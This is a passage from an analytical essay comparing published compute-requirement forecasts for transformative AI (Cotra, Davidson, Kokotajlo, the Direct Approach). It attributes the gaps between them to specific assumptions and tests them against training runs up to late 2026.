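| Enlarge the model to 4 × 10^15 parameters | +2.3 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Train on as many tokens as the published formula requires | +1.8 | 10^35 |
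| Lower the upper bound with the five-sevenths rule | −2.9 | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| Correct the scaling law | −1.9 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Convert from 2022 to 2020 algorithms | +1.0 | 2 × 10^31 |

The figure returns to 10^35 FLOP halfway down the table. The two methods seemed to agree as published only because a much shorter horizon offset a larger model and far more data. Counted regardless of direction, the changes in the table add up to more than 16 orders of magnitude, but the first and last figures differ by only 3.7.

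The larger model and the extra tokens both come from the text length the Direct Approach requires. Under the published formula, a brain-sized model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would pass for human over about 4,500 tokens of text. Raising that length to the default 21,000 tokens adds 4 orders of magnitude to the training computation.

The data rule and the baseline year are hard to separate, because the better split between parameters and data was one of the improvements made between 2020 and 2022. Gundlach and colleagues put its value at 3.7×. More than half of the last step could therefore count as part of the data rule.

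### From 10^36 to 3 × 10^29

The gap between Davidson and Kokotajlo is the widest, and none of it comes from the baseline year. Relaxing Davidson's target from all cognitive tasks to a transformative model lowers the estimate to Cotra's 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo later put the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough at 80%, and rescaling Cotra's distribution to match lowers the estimate to about 2 × 10^32. The remaining 2.8 orders of magnitude depend on what Kokotajlo thinks much smaller budgets could achieve, and he has not published a derivation of that part. Using his original answer of 90% instead of 80% would reduce the remainder to 2.2 orders of magnitude.

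The attribution depends on the order of the first two changes. If we reverse them, treating Davidson's distribution as Cotra's shifted up by one order of magnitude and applying the 80% to it directly, the median falls to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP. Relaxing the target afterwards hardly matters, because 10^35 FLOP now has the same chance of being enough under both distributions.

| Change | OOMs if target comes first | OOMs if target comes second | Average |
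|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the target | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Raise the chance that 10^35 is enough to 80% | −2.7 | −3.4 | −3.1 |
| Kokotajlo's remaining judgement | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

The target could thus account for 5 to 15% of the gap. The lower share is slightly artificial because Kokotajlo gave his 80% for TAI, not for AI that can do every cognitive task.

It is also debatable whether the choice of target explains any of the difference between the medians. Kokotajlo's settings for Davidson's model, 3 × 10^29 FLOP with a gap of two OOMs, are for full automation, which makes the targets identical. The two forecasters then disagree most about AI that can do all cognitive tasks, where they are 6.5 OOMs apart, compared with 5.4 for AI that can do half of them and 4.5 for AI that can do a fifth.

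Another possible explanation attributes nearly the whole gap to one assumption, that next-token prediction is enough. If the rest of Cotra's central case stays the same, training her brain-sized model on her amount of data with feedback on every token takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, only four times Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo may not have reasoned this way.

### Sharing credit when the order matters

One fair way to divide the credit is to make the same changes in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The brain-to-Direct-Approach walk has five changes whose effects depend on the order, which makes 120 possible orders. (The choice of starting case and the conversion to 2020 algorithms stay at the two ends.)

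| Change | OOMs in the order above | Range over all orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on every token | −5.2 | −5.2 to −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Longer text, so a larger model and more data | +4.0 | +1.0 to +5.0 | +2.8 |
| Upper bound to central estimate | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.4 | −2.7 |
| Corrected scaling law | −1.9 | −2.6 to 0 | −1.1 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | +1.0 | 0 to +1.0 | +0.4 |

The five-sevenths rule causes much of the variation because any change that comes after it counts for only five-sevenths as much. The correction to the scaling law has no effect while the brain determines the model's size, but a large effect once the target loss does. The 20-to-1 rule, by contrast, stops mattering when the target loss determines the amount of data.

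Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the results still depend on how the assumptions are divided into steps. For example, splitting text length into separate steps for model size and data would slightly change the averages for the other steps.

### Are the medians surprisingly far apart?

The spread within each method is much wider than the gap between the methods' medians. Epoch AI notes that the requirements in Cotra's framework run from about 10^24 FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 FLOP at the high end of the evolution anchor. That range spans 28 orders of magnitude, over four times the gap between Kokotajlo's and Davidson's medians.

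Small changes in a single forecaster's judgement can also move a median by as much as switching methods does. Cotra gives a 10% chance that training would take more computation than any anchor predicts, but says a figure closer to 25% could be defensible. Under the four-OOM approximation, changing 10% to 25% raises her median by 1.6 OOMs, to about 6 × 10^36 FLOP. This is higher than Davidson's median, even though Cotra's target is easier.

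Suppose each forecaster's median typically misses the truth by about four orders of magnitude (OOMs), which roughly matches the distributions in the first table. If the errors were independent, the difference between two medians would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 OOMs. A gap of 6.5 OOMs would then be unremarkable, especially since it is the widest gap between any pair of medians. The distributions also overlap heavily. About 15% of Cotra's distribution is below Kokotajlo's median, and her own median is at about the 70th percentile of Barnett's.

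But the errors aren't independent, because Davidson and Kokotajlo both drew on Cotra's framework. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.5 OOMs, which makes a gap of 6.5 OOMs quite surprising. We should expect gaps this large between separate methods this uncertain, but Kokotajlo shares most of the others' inputs, so his median should be closer to theirs. He seems to disagree with them about something specific, probably how much long-horizon training a model needs.

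### Ranking the assumptions

The next table ranks the assumptions from both walks by their average contribution, ignoring direction. "Measured" means the value comes from experiments, "derived" means someone calculated it from other inputs, and "judged" means the forecaster chose it.

| Assumption | OOMs | Gap it helps explain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | 4.5 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Judged |
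| Chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough | 3.1 | Davidson and Kokotajlo | Judged |
| Text length and slowdown factor | 2.8 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Judged; model size and data derived from them |
| What far smaller budgets could achieve | 2.8 | Davidson and Kokotajlo | Judged |
| Distance from upper bound to centre | 2.7 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Judged |
| Constants in the scaling law | 1.1 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Measured, then extrapolated |
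| Baseline year | 1.0 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Derived from a measured yearly rate |
| Target | 0.7 | Davidson and Kokotajlo | Judged |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.4 | Cotra and Direct Approach | Measured |

Judgements account for nearly 90% of the total. Better measurements of scaling laws or algorithmic progress would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement between forecasters, although the corrected formula shows that they can still change a single estimate substantially.

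Horizon length comes first, and Cotra was most explicit about the size of her guess here. She thought developers could plausibly shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, but were less likely to shorten it by the five or six needed to reach the short band.

The ranking leaves out assumptions that the forecasters share, because these can't produce a gap. For example, the tenfold adjustment from brain to model shifts both Cotra's and Davidson's estimates by about 1.5 OOMs, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between them. An assumption's rank therefore shows only how much it separates the forecasters' estimates, and a shared assumption could still be the largest source of error in all of them.

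### Published comparisons

Earlier comparisons mostly use dates. In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed five timeline models and five judgement-based forecasts. The models' median years ran from 2052 for Cotra's to beyond 3000 for one that extrapolates the rate of research insights. Many of these models don't include a compute requirement, so a decomposition in FLOP can't include them.

The review came out before the Direct Approach, and it left out Kokotajlo because he had explained his forecast in less detail than others. Indeed, 2.8 OOMs in his median are unexplained. Epoch AI also warned that the forecasts defined TAI differently. It couldn't tell whether people with earlier dates than the models rejected the methods or accepted them with different inputs, though Kokotajlo, at least, accepted them with different inputs.

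In *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024), Convergence Analysis compared Cotra's model, which had a median year of 2052, with the Direct Approach, which had a median of 2033. It found it notable that such different assumptions gave dates within a few decades of each other, but acknowledged that a gap of that size matters a great deal for planning. It also warned that forecasters may influence one another, which is consistent with the case for treating their errors as correlated.

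The walk above gives a less reassuring explanation for the similarity, which is that large differences in the assumptions happened to cancel. It also suggests that little of the 19-year gap comes from the compute requirement. Even with the five-sevenths rule applied, the Direct Approach's published figure is only 1.9 OOMs below Cotra's in 2020 terms. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that difference accounts for three to four years. The rest must come mainly from different projections of spending, chips and algorithms. *Timelines to Transformative AI* separates the compute needed from the time needed to reach it, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes to the gap.

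Its table of Cotra's anchors also differs from her own. The figures for the three horizons, 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP, are one to two OOMs below hers, and the lifetime anchor's 10^24 leaves out her thousandfold increase. With her weights and the four-OOM approximation, those figures would put her median at about 8 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 1.3 OOMs too low. The original reports are therefore a better source of figures for comparing the methods.

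### Errors that create a false gap

Three mistakes can make two forecasters seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

- Mixing baseline years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's median as 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the *Monte Carlo analysis* page for his model labels the same figure "2022 algorithms". A reader who trusted that label and converted it to 2020 would get 9 × 10^36, adding nearly one OOM of disagreement with everyone else.
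- Comparing a bound with a centre. The Direct Approach looks more pessimistic than Cotra's method if we use its published upper bound, but its corrected central figure is about 5,000 times lower than her median.
- Comparing different targets. Cotra's target and Davidson's are easy to confuse, because his summary says he used the same distribution as hers, while his full report moves it up by an order of magnitude.

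Estimates with similar definitions of TAI can still have different targets. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a transformative impact as roughly a tenfold increase in economic growth, from the recent rate of about 3% a year to 30%, which is close to Barnett's threshold. But the report's training requirements don't depend on whether there are enough chips to run the AI widely. An AI that could do half of all tasks would meet the requirement for that share even if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. It would have almost no effect on growth, so TAI would not have arrived by Barnett's definition.

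## Checking the estimates against models trained so far

Nobody can observe how much compute TAI requires until someone builds it, but most of the methods also imply something about smaller training runs. A forecaster can place today's models on a method's scale and check whether they do what the method implies they should. The estimated requirement was probably too low if models have passed it and the world has changed little, and probably too high if models far below it already do much of the work it was meant to cover.

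This comparison tests both the assumed compute requirement and the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. A surprisingly capable model could mean that TAI takes less compute than the forecaster thought, or that better algorithms let the model do more with the same compute. Telling these apart requires a separate measurement of algorithmic progress, and the best available figures range from 3× to 10× a year.

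### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He uses a hypothetical 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. A range of 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore seems reasonable for the largest runs up to late 2026, though an unreleased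 model could be above it.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so six years of growth at that rate would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is below that trend and implies growth of only 2.6× a year.

If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train Claude, they have probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms are. Suppose a study estimates that a model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it used 10^26. The model then looks three times less efficient than it is. Anthropic can't see its rivals' data, but it also believes that it trains more efficiently than they do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November, according to *The Epoch Brief*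 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### The same runs with 2020 algorithms

Cotra assumes a halving time of two to three years, which amounts to a gain of about 1.3× a year, or about 5× over six years. Over the same period, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 729×, and 6× a year to nearly 47,000×. The evidence on algorithmic progress best supports gains of about 3× a year up to 2023 and faster gains since, so the table includes a mixed case.

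| Yearly gain | 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | Medians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | None |
| 3× | 7 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^29 | Lifetime anchor; Kokotajlo's, by the larger run only |
| 3× to 2023, then 6× | 6 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^30 | Lifetime anchor, Kokotajlo's |
| 6× | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^31 | Lifetime anchor, Kokotajlo's; short horizon, by the larger run only |
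| 10× | 10^32 | 5 × 10^32 | Lifetime anchor, Kokotajlo's, short horizon |

No row in the table reaches the genome anchor's 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor, which largely determines Cotra's median, is at least 60 times higher than the largest figure and 50,000 times higher than the mixed case for a run of 10^26.

All of these figures apply the same multiplier to runs of every size, so they could be too low if newer algorithms help large runs more than small ones.

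### What a training total leaves out

In 2020, training FLOP described a model fairly well, because nearly all of the computation went into one pretraining run and the finished model then used about the same amount of computation on every token. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have both made training FLOP a poorer description.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures Kaplan published. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. The companies tested their models under different settings, so small differences between the results mean little. Still, a forecaster relying on loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

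Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total doesn't fully solve the problem, because it isn't equivalent to pretraining compute. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token of text, whereas in reinforcement learning it first has to generate an attempt, and a long attempt may yield only a single signal of success or failure. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP that divide their compute differently between these stages can therefore produce quite different models.

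The new stage also complicates the yearly rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speedups. If he is right, part of the recent gain was a one-off, and applying 6× or 10× to every year since 2020 overstates the models' progress.

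The total also leaves out experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on trials of training recipes before they commit to a long run. A company with only enough chips for the long run couldn't have discovered how to do it. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

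The comparison also depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. In GATE, the 2025 economic model, using 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With that increase, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would count as 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, the equivalent with 2020 algorithms would be 7 × 10^29 to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

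The 6× row should not get the same bonus, because its rate already includes some of the benefit. That rate comes from test scores, and many of the later scores belong to reasoning models. The 3× rate comes from pretraining loss and includes none of the benefit, so computation used at inference may account for part of the gap between the two rows.

Longer answers can replace some training, so a requirement no longer corresponds to a single amount of training computation. They also make the comparison with the brain ambiguous. Nesov guesses that recent Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token. At normal reading speed, that comes to about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, which is 1/200 of Cotra's figure for the brain and 1/2,000 of her figure for a transformative model. But if the model writes a hundred tokens of hidden reasoning for each one it shows, it uses about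 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second of visible output, half of the brain's rate. Whether today's models use much less computation than a brain or about as much therefore depends on whether we count the hidden reasoning.

### Predictions and abilities

Models trained at this scale can do difficult technical work. In early 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, had built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches. In December, as Radar Digital reported, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, which was research mathematics as well as security work. The models involved were unreleased and may have used more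 compute than the public ones.

The lifetime anchor looks too low. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs over childhood and youth, and PaLM's training exceeded that in 2022, even without counting algorithmic progress. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold, which kept it above the largest training runs for a while. But if algorithmic progress is counted at 3× a year or more, the runs of 2026 have also passed the adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP.

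The long-horizon and evolution anchors look too high, at least as central estimates. If algorithms improved by 3× to 6× a year, a 2026 training run is between ten million and a billion times smaller than the long-horizon median. If research ability required close to 10^38 FLOP, it would be strange for models so far below that level to show so much of it. Someone could still defend the long-horizon anchor by arguing that the models' successes come from tasks with checkable answers.

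Davidson's framework is easier to test than most because it makes predictions for partial automation. With a gain of 3× a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP falls well short of the 10^30 at which AI starts doing tasks on his curve, which is hard to reconcile with the browser exploits. At 6×, the curve implies that AI could do about 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks, worth some $3 trillion a year at 2020 earnings. Checking that figure would require data on how much work companies could profitably hand over to AI within a year, which test scores don't provide. Even if the curve proved wrong at the bottom, that would be little evidence against the 10^36 at the top, because only a rough formula connects the two.

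The Direct Approach predicts how long a text a model can write that still passes for human. With the corrected scaling law and the default slowdown, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 should pass for about 3,200 tokens if algorithms have improved by 3× a year since 2022, or about 5,200 tokens if they have improved by 6× a year. Both lengths are shorter than a typical scientific paper. A fair test would need expert judges, and it would need a model straight out of pretraining because reinforcement learning changes how models write. Showing that the upper bound is too low would require training a model at that scale. But models are already doing original mathematics at a level of compute where the method predicts they won't pass for human over a whole paper, which supports the idea that imitating human work takes more compute than doing the work competently.

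Barnett's central estimate is also hard to judge. His estimate of 10^32 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms, and a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2026 is equivalent to between 3 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP with those algorithms. His distribution gave only a 6 to 11% chance that this amount would be enough for TAI, so he would have expected no TAI yet.

Kokotajlo's estimate is the closest to being tested. His 3 × 10^29 FLOP is about four times what a run of 10^26 reaches at 3× a year and a sixteenth of what it reaches at 6×. At the higher rate, Grok-3 had already passed his estimate in February 2025. That doesn't refute him, because his estimate is a median, which leaves a 50% chance that the requirement is higher, and Davidson's definition of a requirement also allows two to five years of experiments with that much compute. If 6× is right and nothing transformative has happened by 2030, his figure will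 start to look too low.

### Crox's report card and Alexander's verdict

Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. In a 2025 report card described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Crox used Epoch AI's data and found that it grew 10.7× a year. Physical compute grew 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3×, while the forecasters had assumed about 1.3× for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the error. Over six years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2,200 at the forecast rate and 1.5 million at the measured rate.

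Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this component than on any of her model's other three main components. Her main source was the study of image classifiers that found a gain of 1.7× a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

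When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved to 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got the hard part about right and went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress. He thinks her anchors fit how much AI has progressed since 2020 and how much progress still seems to be needed.

The date of 2030 provides very little support for any particular compute requirement. At a growth rate of 10.7× a year, changing the requirement by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years. Alexander says that current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and almost any requirement between 10^32 and 10^38 would have given a date within that range.

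His other argument depends on an impression of how much progress remains. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and six years of growth at 10.7× a year adds 6.2 orders of magnitude. If that growth has taken us halfway to TAI, and each order of magnitude brings equal progress, the requirement is about 7 × 10^35 FLOP. If it has taken us two thirds of the way, the requirement is 6 × 10^32, and if nine tenths, 2 × 10^30. People who use the same models every day disagree about this fraction.

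Alexander also says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, since models can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't transformative. This confuses task length with effective horizon length, so the short-horizon anchor can't be ruled out until training runs have clearly passed 10^31 FLOP without producing transformative AI.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, doubted that one bad input explains the error. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work from and few other inputs she could have changed, and that even rounding that study's rate up would have left her date far too late. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update contained about five changes that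 shortened her forecast, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

There is no good way to test a claim about unconscious motives. But the exchange shows a weakness in Alexander's verdict that her requirement was about right. She had already started to revise that figure, and some of those changes, such as her lower bar for TAI, reduced it.

Another critic of the retrospective says that the requirement was always the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Like Alexander's view, this is an impression. A more promising suggestion is to apply her framework to something AI has already achieved, such as human-level vision. The person who proposed this thinks recent progress in vision would have been far ahead of the framework's predictions, which would mean that it overestimates requirements in general. Vision is a fairer test than TAI because the answer is known, although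 the result would still depend on the horizon length chosen for vision.

The retrospective also reports a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's median forecast. Wider ranges for those rates would have improved the forecast of the date, but not the estimate of the computation needed.

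### Updating on the absence of TAI

A forecaster can repeat Cotra's and Epoch AI's corrections for the absence of TAI with the runs of 2026. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each possible requirement is proportional to

old probability × chance of no TAI by now if that were the requirement

The second factor is 1 for a requirement far above today's runs, but for one below them it depends on how quickly developers would have succeeded. Setting it to 0 for those lower requirements would rule them out, which is too harsh because developers need time to experiment and may hold back on purpose, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks. Developers also keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model that month scored 186.3 on AECI, about seven points above Fable 5.2.

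The table applies the rule to the four-OOM approximation of Cotra's distribution, starting from a median of 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP. The last two columns use factors of 0.5 and 0 for every requirement at or below 10^26 FLOP, the size of a 2026 training run.

| The run with 2020 algorithms | Probability at or below it | New median, factor 0.5 | New median, factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (1.3× a year) | 6% | 3 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^35 |
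| 7 × 10^28 (3×) | 13% | 5 × 10^35 | 1.5 × 10^36 |
| 6 × 10^29 (3×, then 6×) | 17% | 7 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 5 × 10^30 (6×) | 21% | 10^36 | 7 × 10^36 |

With a factor of 0.5, the median rises by less than one order of magnitude in every case. The harshest version raises it by only about 1.6 orders of magnitude, because she put most of her probability on requirements that nobody has come close to testing.

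The models' capabilities are evidence for a lower requirement, and this could easily matter more. Suppose a forecaster thinks that models as capable as today's would be four times as likely at this scale if the requirement were below 10^35 FLOP as if it were above. Cotra's probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough then rises from 49% to 79%, about the same as Kokotajlo's 80%, and simple rescaling lowers her median to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The factor of four is a judgement, and nobody has measured anything like it.

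The next runs will extend the test a little. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take 3 × 10^30 FLOP if algorithms improve 3× a year, or 4 × 10^32 if they improve 6× a year. The lower figure is ten times Kokotajlo's median, and the higher one is also well above Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Her medium-horizon anchor would still be between 70 and 10,000 times higher than these figures.
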